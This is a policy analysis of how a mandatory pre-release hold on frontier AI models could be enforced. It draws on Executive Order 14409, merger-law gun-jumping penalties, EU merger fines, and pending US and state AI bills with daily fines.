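# Enforcing a pre-release AI hold against premature release

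## What a pre-release hold is and what enforcing it requires

A pre-release hold bars a developer from releasing a new AI model for a period after it notifies a government of the model. During the hold, the developer lets government testers use the model to learn what it can do, especially for someone who means harm, and keeps it from everyone else. The hold also gives other people time to prepare. If a new model finds software flaws faster than human experts do, a month's warning gives banks and utilities a chance to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool.

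A hold gives the government less power than a license requirement, under which a developer can't release until the government approves. Under a hold, the developer may release when the hold expires, and officials who want a longer delay must find another legal ground for it. A developer therefore breaks a hold only by releasing too early. Under a 30-day hold, for example, a release is unlawful on day 20 but lawful on day 31.

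The developer holds back a set of files. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it, for example by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. In a hosted release, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests to those servers. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account or switch the model off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. It can later take them down, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

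### Executive Order 14409

The United States has part of what a hold requires, but no rule that forbids early release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Two months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that detects complicated software vulnerabilities and works out how to exploit them. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

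Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The test considers only cyber capability, so a model with alarming skill in biology but modest skill in hacking would not be covered.

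The other job was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

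The order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to the trusted partners, which may happen well before public release. Much of the coverage blurs this distinction. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), like other accounts, describes a window before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered the government three days would still comply with the text. Section 3 also does not ban releasing the model while officials are examining it, so a hold would require an additional prohibition.

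Section 3(c) of the order also states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A general clause at the end states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer whose review dragged on would have no claim under it.

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft in May but postponed it. That draft had a window of up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE, which cites Politico. Industry representatives objected that this would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and the signed version cut the window to 30 days.

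### Why commentators call it licensing

The word "voluntary" soon looked doubtful. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to both. The government worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they came back. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the public. On July 21, Forlini reports, Google said it had also given the government a model before release.

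Commentators who agree on little else concluded that the order created a de facto licensing system. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as an involuntary licensing and preapproval regime, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the result "a licensing system in disguise". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest argument. It argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best product will treat the next government request as mandatory. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a similar point in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Ji calls the arrangement a system of soft compliance, in which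 a developer has no room to refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk.

It is hard to dispute that developers felt pressure, but less clear what the government was punishing. The Center for American Progress treats the export controls as a penalty for failing to comply with official requests, while allowing that they may have been legitimate on security grounds. But according to the Cato Institute, Anthropic maintains that it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. If so, a developer can cooperate with a review and still lose its product, and the threat of export controls gives it little reason to wait out any particular number of days. In these accounts, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI released a model in defiance of a review, so it is unknown how the government would respond to a company that did.

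The legal basis is also weak. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. Export controls rest on a statute, but it covers sending technology abroad and sets no date before which a model must stay private. No federal statute makes it an offense to release a model before testing ends, so a developer that ignored the 30 days would not be fined, although bills in Congress could change that.

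The order may still help a later Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a mandatory regime would need a government benchmark for determining when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. It adds that the order sets up such a benchmark but expressly does not create a mandatory regime.

### The unpublished framework

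The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. A White House official confirmed this on August 3 without giving any details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went over it with more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

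In September, more than 25 organizations from left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework's text, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. They argued that secrecy favors the biggest laboratories, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records, and Allen (2026) introduces the case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

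The framework stayed secret through the autumn. On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examines the government's index of them. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government cites a draft executive order from May, which it also withholds, as the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 records are nearly all emails to AI laboratories naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework was complete. Officials were already deciding who could have early access to a model while the rules for those decisions were still in draft, which lends some support to the talk of licensing. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny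 had found no court ruling on the refusal.

Secrecy about the rules is mostly a problem of trust and fairness in a voluntary program, but it would make a hold with penalties almost impossible to enforce, because a court cannot easily fine a company for breaking a rule it had no way to read. Even people familiar with the process seem unsure of the rules. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in September that it was still unclear how a developer should approach the government, who reviews the models, and which models are covered.

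According to 高, two people at the August 4 meeting confirmed that administration advisers had told the companies the government would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models under the framework. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. If these accounts are right, the review leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, and covers only models that the developer can switch off after a mistake.

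### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed a further agreement. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) describes voluntary steps that concern how a company runs itself. Each company is to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to evaluate what the auditors report.

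Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The text leaves room to turn the steps into law later. According to the Associated Press, none of the steps requires a company to wait before releasing a model, and none carries a penalty. No court could enforce the accord, but a company that broke its word would risk its reputation and its standing with the White House. Its standing with the White House may matter a good deal after what happened to Anthropic in June.

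Some developers delay models voluntarily. Rugaber and colleagues note that the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But a company can end a self-imposed delay whenever it chooses.

### The example of merger law

The closest working example of a waiting period backed by a fine comes from merger law. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice and then wait, usually for 30 days, before they complete the deal. During that time, officials decide whether to demand more information or go to court. If they do neither, the companies may proceed without anyone's approval. Companies that complete the deal early, or start running the two businesses as one, commit what lawyers call gun-jumping, and a court can fine them for each day of the violation. A hold needs a duty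 to notify, a waiting period, a ban on acting before it ends, and a penalty for breaking the ban, and merger law has all four. Executive Order 14409 offers developers only a way to give notice and a window of time, with no ban on early release and no penalty.

Applying the fine to AI raises four questions. What counts as a release when a model may go in stages from government testers to trusted partners to paying customers? Who is at fault if the weights are stolen or a careless supplier leaks them? What is the sanction, and is it large enough to outweigh the gain from reaching the market a few weeks before a competitor? Can anyone undo the release? Fable 5 could go offline in June 2026 because it ran on servers Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, an order to withdraw the model would not have removed the copies already downloaded.

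## How merger law fines companies that do not wait

The American rule comes from the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, codified at title 15, section 18a of the U.S. Code. Its two-sentence penalty clause specifies who owes the fine, how it grows and who can sue for it. Agency rules determine when a violation begins, and negotiation determines how much of the maximum a company pays.

### The duty to wait

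The duty to notify and wait covers purchases of shares or assets above a threshold that changes each year with the size of the economy. In 2024 the lowest threshold was $119.5 million. The 30-day wait starts when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice have received completed filings from both buyer and seller. In a cash tender offer, where a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares, the wait is 15 days.

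The agencies can end the wait early. They can also extend it by demanding more documents before it expires, and it can then last up to 30 days after the companies hand them over. Only a court can extend it beyond that. In practice, a contested merger can be on hold for most of a year.

The ban applies even if the waiting period has not started. A company that never files may not close the deal at all, so it gains no legal advantage by keeping quiet. The government also does not have to show that the merger would have hurt competition, because the offense is acting before officials have had a chance to review the deal. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC* (2025) explains that the process does not require anyone to decide beforehand whether a deal is anticompetitive.

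### How the days add up

Anyone who fails to comply owes up to $10,000 "for each day during which such person is in violation", but inflation adjustments have since raised that maximum. It rose to $11,000 in late 1996 and, according to Cooley's *Failure to Comply with the HSR Act* (2016), from $16,000 to $40,000 on August 1, 2016. It has been $53,088 since January 17, 2025.

The penalty was expected to rise to about $54,540 for 2026 but didn't. The yearly adjustment depends on October consumer price figures, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics couldn't produce because of the 2025 government shutdown. In a White House budget office memorandum, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026) therefore told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts. The government's online edition of federal regulations still listed $53,088 on July 13, 2026 (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary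 penalty amounts*, 2025). That amount applies to any penalty assessed after January 17, 2025, even if the violation happened earlier.

A violation can begin well before a deal closes. Under the FTC's rules, a buyer acquires a business when it gains "beneficial ownership", meaning that it owns the business in substance. Signs of this include making the target's everyday decisions, taking on its gains and losses, and receiving its confidential commercial information. A buyer that runs the target during the waiting period has therefore acquired it, even though no shares have changed hands.

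The last day counted toward the fine depends on what the companies did wrong. If the buyer took control too soon, the count stops when it gives control back. If the companies closed without filing, the count continues for as long as the buyer keeps what it bought. In the 2026 case against the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences, the government alleged a violation on every day from the closing to the day it filed suit.

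### Who owes the fine and who can collect it

Buyer and seller each owe a separate daily fine, which doubles the maximum in an ordinary two-party case. The clause also covers "any officer, director, or partner" who fails to comply, so an executive can in principle be fined personally, but in the XCL and Edwards cases the agencies sued only companies.

The FTC can't impose this fine by itself. It investigates, its commissioners vote to refer the case, and the Department of Justice sues in federal court. The Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) in the XCL case notes that competitors and customers have no right to sue under the Act. Enforcement therefore depends on whether the two agencies choose to act. *FTC Imposes Record $5.6M Gun Jumping Fine*, by the law firm McCarter & English, describes gun-jumping cases as rare.

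In both cases the government filed its complaint and an agreed judgment on the same day. The public then has at least 60 days to comment on such a settlement before a judge decides whether it serves the public interest. The judge may not rewrite the complaint or substitute a better remedy, and considers only whether the settlement falls within a reasonable range. Because the companies settled without admitting anything, the accounts of their conduct below are the government's allegations.

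### XCL, Verdun and EP Energy

The most detailed of these accounts concerns three oil producers. On July 26, 2021, Verdun Oil and XCL Resources, sister companies under the same management, agreed to buy EP Energy for $1.445 billion. EP competed with XCL in Utah and with Verdun in Texas.

The contract gave the buyers control at once. EP needed their approval for any operation expected to cost more than $250,000, a low figure in oil drilling. On the day of signing, XCL had EP stop work on its new wells, which would leave EP short of oil it had promised to customers. The parties had foreseen this and agreed in the contract that the buyers would bear the cost of any shortage. XCL's staff dealt directly with EP's customers and covered the missing deliveries. In Texas, Verdun noticed that some of EP's contracts were priced below the market and told EP to raise the prices, which it did.

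Around August 17, after the companies realized that the FTC would conduct a full investigation, XCL let EP resume drilling. The violation continued because the approval rights were still in force. It ended on October 27, when the parties amended the contract and EP could run its own business again. The government counted 94 days of violation, including the first and last days. The waiting period lasted about five months longer, until March 25, 2022.

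The Department of Justice's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comment* (2025) gives the maximum fine at the time of the conduct as $46,517 a day. For 94 days, that comes to $4,372,598 for each violator. The judgment assigns half the fine to EP and half to XCL and Verdun jointly, so the maximum for two violators was $8,745,196. The companies paid $5,684,377, or 65% of that maximum, which matches the share the department reports. Had the government counted XCL and Verdun separately, the maximum would have been about $13.1 million.

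The FTC announced the penalty as the largest for gun-jumping in American history. It was about 0.4% of the purchase price, and the maximum would have been about 0.6%. The buyers evidently valued early control highly. Their bid depended on it, and XCL executives wrote during the negotiations that they had "moved materially on price" and could not give it up. The daily formula for the penalty does not depend on how much early control was worth to them.

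After its investigation, the FTC also required the companies to sell all of EP's Utah operations to another producer, Crescent Energy. That order addressed the merger's effect on competition, and the FTC could have sought it even if the companies had waited as required. The government did not sue for the fine until January 7, 2025, more than three years after the violation had ended.

### Gemstar, Flakeboard and Legends

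The previous record was set in 2003. Gemstar and TV Guide, two suppliers of on-screen television program guides, notified the government of their merger in November 1999 and completed it on July 12, 2000. The stock involved was worth over $7 billion at the time of the notice, according to the Department of Justice's complaint (2003). The government alleged that the companies had stopped competing before the closing. Wiggin and Dana's *Record Setting Fine in ‘Gun-Jumping’ / Premerger Coordination Action* (2003) summarizes the main charges as fixing prices and dividing up customers.

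The merged company paid $5.67 million, which the Department of Justice described as the full maximum of $11,000 a day for each company. That implies a violation of about 258 days. The fine was less than a tenth of one percent of the value of the stock that changed hands. XCL and its partners broke the record 22 years later by less than $20,000. The daily maximum had roughly quadrupled by then, but their violation was shorter and they paid only part of the maximum.

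The 2014 case against two particleboard makers, Flakeboard and SierraPine, added a second kind of payment, the surrender of profits. While the government was reviewing their planned merger, the companies coordinated to close a mill and transfer its customers. They later dropped the merger because of antitrust concerns. They paid $3.8 million in HSR penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Reaches $5 Million Settlement with Flakeboard*, and gave up another $1.15 million in profits, according to Cahill's *Rival Manufacturers Reach $5 Million Settlement with DOJ for Illegal Premerger Coordination* (2014).

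Lawyers call the second kind of payment disgorgement. The HSR penalty clause covers only the daily sum, but the government had also charged the companies under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the general ban on agreements that restrain competition. Disgorgement is based on the money a violation brought in, so it fills one of the gaps in the daily formula. It works best when someone can trace the profit, for example to a known group of customers who switched suppliers.

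In August 2024 the department sued Legends Hospitality, alleging that it had taken control of its competitor ASM Global during the waiting period. Legends agreed to pay $3.5 million. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses Record Gun Jumping Penalty Secured by FTC* (2025) notes that the XCL settlement followed only a few months later. The short gap may mean that the agencies had become more willing to sue, but the penalties remained in the single-digit millions.

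### A deal built to avoid the wait

A case from July 2026 involved companies that skipped the wait altogether. Edwards wanted to buy JC Medical, a developer of heart valves, from Genesis MedTech. It was also secretly negotiating to buy JenaValve, the only other company with a competing device in American clinical trials. A review of either deal would probably have exposed the problem with Edwards owning both companies.

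Genesis wouldn't sell for less than the filing threshold of $119.5 million. The parties therefore set the price at $115 million, plus later payments valued at about $1.8 million, and did not file. Edwards separately invested $25 million in Genesis. The deal closed on July 22, 2024, and Edwards agreed to buy JenaValve the next day. Edwards had told JenaValve that the first purchase wasn't reviewed because it was "below the threshold! Intentional".

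Under the FTC's rules, the Act applies to the substance of a transaction, regardless of any device companies use to avoid it. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) therefore treated the investment as part of the price and alleged that both companies were in violation every day up to July 13, 2026. The maximum penalty for those 722 days was about $38.3 million for each company. Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million. The FTC called the total the largest penalty ever for failing to file, and noted that both companies deny any violation.

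Edwards also agreed that for five years it will notify the FTC and wait before buying any part of a company that sells or tests this type of valve in the United States, even if the deal is too small for the HSR Act to cover. A court had already blocked the JenaValve purchase in January 2026, in a separate case about competition.

### From the maximum to the sum paid

The three cases with a known count of days show how loosely the settlement follows the maximum. Each maximum below is for two violators.

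| Case | Days | Daily maximum for each violator | Total maximum | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemstar and TV Guide (2003) | about 258 | $11,000 | $5.67 million | $5.67 million | 100% |
| XCL, Verdun and EP Energy (2025) | 94 | $46,517 | $8.75 million | $5.68 million | 65% |
| Edwards and Genesis (2026) | 722 | $53,088 | $76.7 million | $12 million | 16% |

The fines behind the 2026 average differ widely. Edwards paid about 26% of the maximum fine it faced and Genesis about 5%, close to the figures in the National Law Review. In the XCL case, the seller paid exactly as much as the buyers.

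The department's explanations don't account for these differences. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Edwards says the department reduced the penalty partly because the companies were willing to settle, which avoided a long investigation and trial. The department had explained the XCL penalty in almost the same words. Willingness to settle thus supported discounts of 35%, 74% and 95%, yet Gemstar also settled and got no discount. A company deciding whether to wait can calculate the maximum penalty but has little basis for predicting how much of it it will have to pay.

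The $12 million fine was about 8% of everything Edwards paid or promised under the two agreements, and the maximum fine would have been more than half. For XCL, the maximum was well under 1% of the deal's value. Because the formula multiplies the number of days by a fixed sum, the maximum can be a large share of a small deal that goes unreported for two years but a tiny share of a large deal that is in violation for three months.

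Harm to the public is also not part of the formula for the maximum fine. The one member of the public who commented on the XCL settlement asked whether the fine would address any harm to drivers paying more for gasoline. The Department of Justice answered that its complaint had not alleged harm to consumers and that the penalty was for the HSR violation. Yet the Department had stressed in the complaint that the companies cut back drilling while Americans faced soaring gasoline prices. Prosecutors can mention harm when they describe a case, and it may affect how much of the maximum they demand.

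### The European formula

European law ties the maximum fine to the size of the company. The European Union's Merger Regulation of 2004 requires companies to notify the European Commission of a large merger and wait for clearance before carrying it out. If the Commission misses its deadline, the merger counts as cleared. Because companies must wait for a decision, the European system is closer to a license than to a hold.

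Notifying and waiting are separate duties with separate fines. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its total annual turnover for breaching either one, intentionally or through negligence. The American clause does not require intent or negligence, although the agencies often do not penalize a first accidental failure to file.

A company that closes a deal without notifying anyone breaks both duties. The salmon producer Marine Harvest did this and was fined €10 million for each breach. It objected that the Commission was punishing it twice for the same conduct, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld both fines in 2020. The court held that a failure to notify happens at a single moment, when the company goes ahead without having filed, while carrying out the merger too early is a continuing violation that lasts as long as the unlawful situation does. This distinction matters for any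 daily penalty.

The Regulation also has a daily payment, meant to make a company obey an order. The Commission first orders the company to do something, such as supply information or undo a merger, and sets a date. If the company misses the date, the Commission can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each working day of delay. The American fine, by contrast, builds up from the first day of the violation, before any official has noticed.

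The Regulation requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets a fine within the 10% limit. It sets no daily amount, and the Commission's published method for calculating cartel fines does not cover mergers. Fines have varied widely. The telecommunications group Altice was fined €124.5 million in 2018, and the gene-sequencing company Illumina was fined €432 million in 2023. Illumina's fine no longer applied after the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had lacked jurisdiction over the deal.

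Both the United States and the European Union penalized Canon's 2016 purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business, in which a temporary owner held the voting shares while regulators reviewed the deal. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million in the United States, about 75% of the maximum according to the National Law Review. The European Commission fined Canon alone €28 million, which was several times the American penalty but less than 1% of what the law allowed. Canon had annual sales of around €30 billion, so it could have faced a fine of about €3 billion for each breach.

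The American formula works poorly for large companies, and the European one for companies that sell very little. At today's rate, a full year of violation costs an American company at most $19.4 million, whether its annual sales are $50 million or $500 billion. A limit based on turnover rises with the company's sales. Gemstar-TV Guide had revenues of about $1.4 billion in 2001, so a 10% limit would have been about $140 million, roughly 25 times what it paid. A young company with $1 million in sales could owe at most $100,000 for each breach in Europe, while its maximum fine in the United States would pass that figure on the second day of violation.

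Neither limit depends on what the company gained by acting early or on the damage it did. The Commission can still consider damage when judging how serious a breach was, and American prosecutors can do so informally.

### What an AI hold could borrow

Much of this would transfer to AI with little change. The most useful part is that the government only has to prove that a company acted early. Under a similar rule for AI, it would have to show that the hold applied and that the developer released the model before it expired. It would not have to convince a court that the model was dangerous, which experts might dispute for years. A public release would also be easier to prove than most gun-jumping, which investigators have to piece together from contracts and internal email.

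The rule against avoidance devices would matter too. If a hold covered only models above a certain capability threshold, a developer would have a reason to keep its test results just under it, or to release a model in parts that cross it only when combined. A law that applied to the substance of the release could cover such schemes. A further step, modeled on the order against Edwards, could be to require a developer caught evading the hold to give notice of every new model for some years, including models below the threshold.

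Copying the daily count would be harder, because it relies on a wait that can last a long time. Suppose a developer gives proper notice and releases its model on day 20 of a fixed 30-day hold. The violation ends when the hold expires, so it lasts 11 days, counting day 20, and the developer could owe at most $583,968 at the HSR rate. A developer that never gave notice could owe more, because the hold would not have started and the days of violation would accumulate until it filed and waited. The daily count therefore gives a developer a good reason to notify the government but a much weaker reason to wait out the last ten days.

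Another part of the HSR Act offers a way around this. If companies substantially fail to file, or to answer a demand for more documents, and the agencies apply to a court, the court must extend the waiting period until the companies comply. A law on AI could go further and stop the hold's clock for as long as a model is unlawfully available. A developer that released on day 20 would then still have to give the testers 11 days after it withdrew the model, and the fine would grow until the withdrawal.

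Delayed fines would be a bigger problem for AI than they are for mergers. The government settled with Gemstar two and a half years after the merger closed, and with XCL more than three years after the violation ended. An oil field is still there after three years, but an AI developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then, and would have earned whatever it was going to earn from releasing early.

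The daily fine also makes sense only if a violator can stop. XCL and Verdun ended their violation by amending a contract, after which EP made its own decisions again, and the FTC could still split off the Utah business the following spring. Even mergers are not always this easy to reverse. The Department of Justice acknowledged in its complaint against XCL that it may be difficult to restore competition fully once a deal is complete, and by the time Flakeboard and SierraPine dropped their merger, the mill had closed and its customers had moved.

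A hosted release resembles the XCL case because the developer chooses each further day of exposure by keeping the model online. After an open-weight release, the developer cannot stop copies from circulating, so a law with a daily fine would have to define whether the violation ends when the developer takes down its download page or continues while copies circulate.

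## What AI laws and bills would charge for an early release

No AI law enacted in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to wait a fixed number of days between notifying the government of a model and releasing it. The enacted laws mainly fine developers for failing to publish reports or refusing to give access. Some bills in Congress would punish the release itself, often at $1 million a day, about 19 times the daily merger rate of $53,088. These penalties would apply to releasing a model without joining a testing program, without registering, or against an official's order. A developer that had met those conditions could release the model while government testers were still working.

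The offense a law defines determines how a developer can stop a daily fine. If the offense is a missing report, the developer can publish the report and keep the model available. If the offense is breaking a hold, the developer has to withdraw the model or wait for the hold to end.

The table compares the main penalty clauses.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Act punished | Amount | Who imposes or collects it | Open-weight release named? |
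|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Expired in January 2025 | Any breach of the Act or its regulations | Up to $1 million a day | A Commerce Department official | Yes |
| Same bill | Expired | Knowingly releasing a model the government has prohibited | Up to 10 years in prison | Federal prosecutors, in court | Yes |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Pending | Not joining the testing program, or releasing a model without doing so | At least $1 million a day | Not specified | Yes |
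| FRONTIER Act, July text | Pending; one sponsor has issued a revision | Missing or false reports, and other breaches of its transparency and audit rules | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day a new violation | Federal or participating state attorneys general, in court | Yes |
| Same bill | Pending | Developing, releasing or operating a model while unregistered | $10,000 a day | Same | Yes |
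| California's SB 53 | In force | Missing or false reports, or failure to follow the developer's own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general, in court | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Missing reports or false statements | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | State attorney general, in court | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines available since August 2, 2026 | Breach of the model rules, or refusal of information or access | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Yes, with partial exemptions |

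### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill with the harshest of these daily fines. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered model without complying. Anyone who broke either rule "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation".

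The clause sets a minimum penalty but no maximum, whereas merger law sets only a maximum. In the merger cases, the government settled for between 5% and 100% of that maximum. A statutory minimum would leave prosecutors less room to reduce the penalty, though they could still agree to count fewer days. At this bill's rate, the 94 days of violation in the XCL case would have cost the three oil companies at least $94 million, rather than the $5.7 million they paid.

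Though severe, the bill contains no hold. A developer complies by participating and answering requests. The department must give each participant a formal report on the risks it found, but the developer doesn't have to wait for that report before releasing the model. A cooperative developer that released its model on day 20 of a 30-day test would face no penalty.

The bill also doesn't define "participate". A developer that joined the program but took three weeks to hand over its training data may or may not be in violation for those three weeks. With at least $1 million a day at stake, the two sides would fight over the starting date first. A developer that refused to join and released anyway would break both rules at once, and the bill doesn't specify whether it would owe $1 million or $2 million a day. The Marine Harvest ruling offers little guidance, because EU merger law sets a separate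 fine for each duty.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, its two sponsors were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### A review period without a duty to wait

An earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, was closer in structure to merger law. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it in the U.S. Senate on December 19, 2024, and it expired about two weeks later when that Congress ended. Its penalty section is still worth reading for what it omits.

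Anyone who wanted to release a covered model would first have had to test it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and notify a new Under Secretary of Commerce of the findings. The Under Secretary could then have opened a review, and would have had to finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice. If the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks, the Under Secretary could have prohibited the release. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model would have carried up to 10 years in prison.

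The prohibition applied only to a model "that has been prohibited from deployment". The enforcement section did not bar a developer from releasing a model on day 20 of the 90-day review, after giving notice but before the Under Secretary had decided. A developer that expected a prohibition would have had a reason to release early. If the model was open-weight, people would already have copied it by the time it was prohibited on day 90.

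Regulations could have closed the gap. The Secretary of Commerce had the power to set timelines for the testing and notice duties, and could perhaps have required notice 90 days before a release. An early release would then have broken a regulation, which carried a fine of up to $1 million a day. The offense would have been only civil, because the prison term applied to prohibited models. It is uncertain whether the power to set timelines included the power to impose a waiting period, and a developer facing a large fine would have had good reason to contest it. The HSR Act avoids this problem because its waiting period is in the statute itself.

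### The FRONTIER Act

The bill with the most detailed penalties came from the House. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broad discussion draft with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. In July they introduced the draft's rules on advanced models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

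The bill requires a developer to publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" its release. The report covers the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk. Because the developer can publish the report and release the model at the same time, the government gets no time to examine the model first. A developer that publishes the report after the release owes up to $1 million for each day of delay, but one that publishes it on time owes nothing, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

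A developer that gives a model to selected users under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may delay the public report until the wider release. It must still send the report to the Commerce Department by the day those users get access. Officials would therefore learn of a confidential preview by the day it began, and might have some weeks before the public got the model, though the developer would decide how many.

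One clause does penalize the release itself. It bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a covered model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The statement identifies the company, its offices, main owners and contacts, but doesn't cover any particular model, so a registered company can release as many models as it likes. The fine for failing to register is a flat $10,000 a day, less than a fifth of the merger rate.

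Even that figure is in some doubt, because the general fine of up to $1 million applies to any violation of the transparency section, which includes the registration rule. Courts usually prefer a specific penalty to a general one, so $10,000 is the more likely reading, but a prosecutor could argue for the larger sum.

The bill's highest fine is for disobeying an emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and orders a developer to restrict it, each violation carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation is a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The fine would apply to a release the Secretary had forbidden, but not to one made before anyone in the government had finished examining the model.

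Unlike the Senate bills, the bill also lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a developer offers a model that calls for a new risk assessment. A developer that had offered a model on its own servers for six months and then decided to publish the weights would have to publish a new report. A law with a hold could similarly start a new hold at that point, since a model that was safe enough to offer under supervision may not be safe to give away.

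The 2024 bill, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and both House texts all use the figure of $1 million, although the offenses range from defying a government prohibition to posting a document late. Drafters seem to have copied the figure from one bill to the next rather than estimated what an early release is worth or what harm it might do.

### Bills that would require approval

By early December 2026, Congress had stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison covers how each bill would control a release, but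 not the size of the fines.

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It is a licensing law that requires a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A violation of a fixed hold ends when the hold expires, but an unlicensed release remains a violation until the developer withdraws the model or the regulator approves it, so even a modest daily fine could grow very large.

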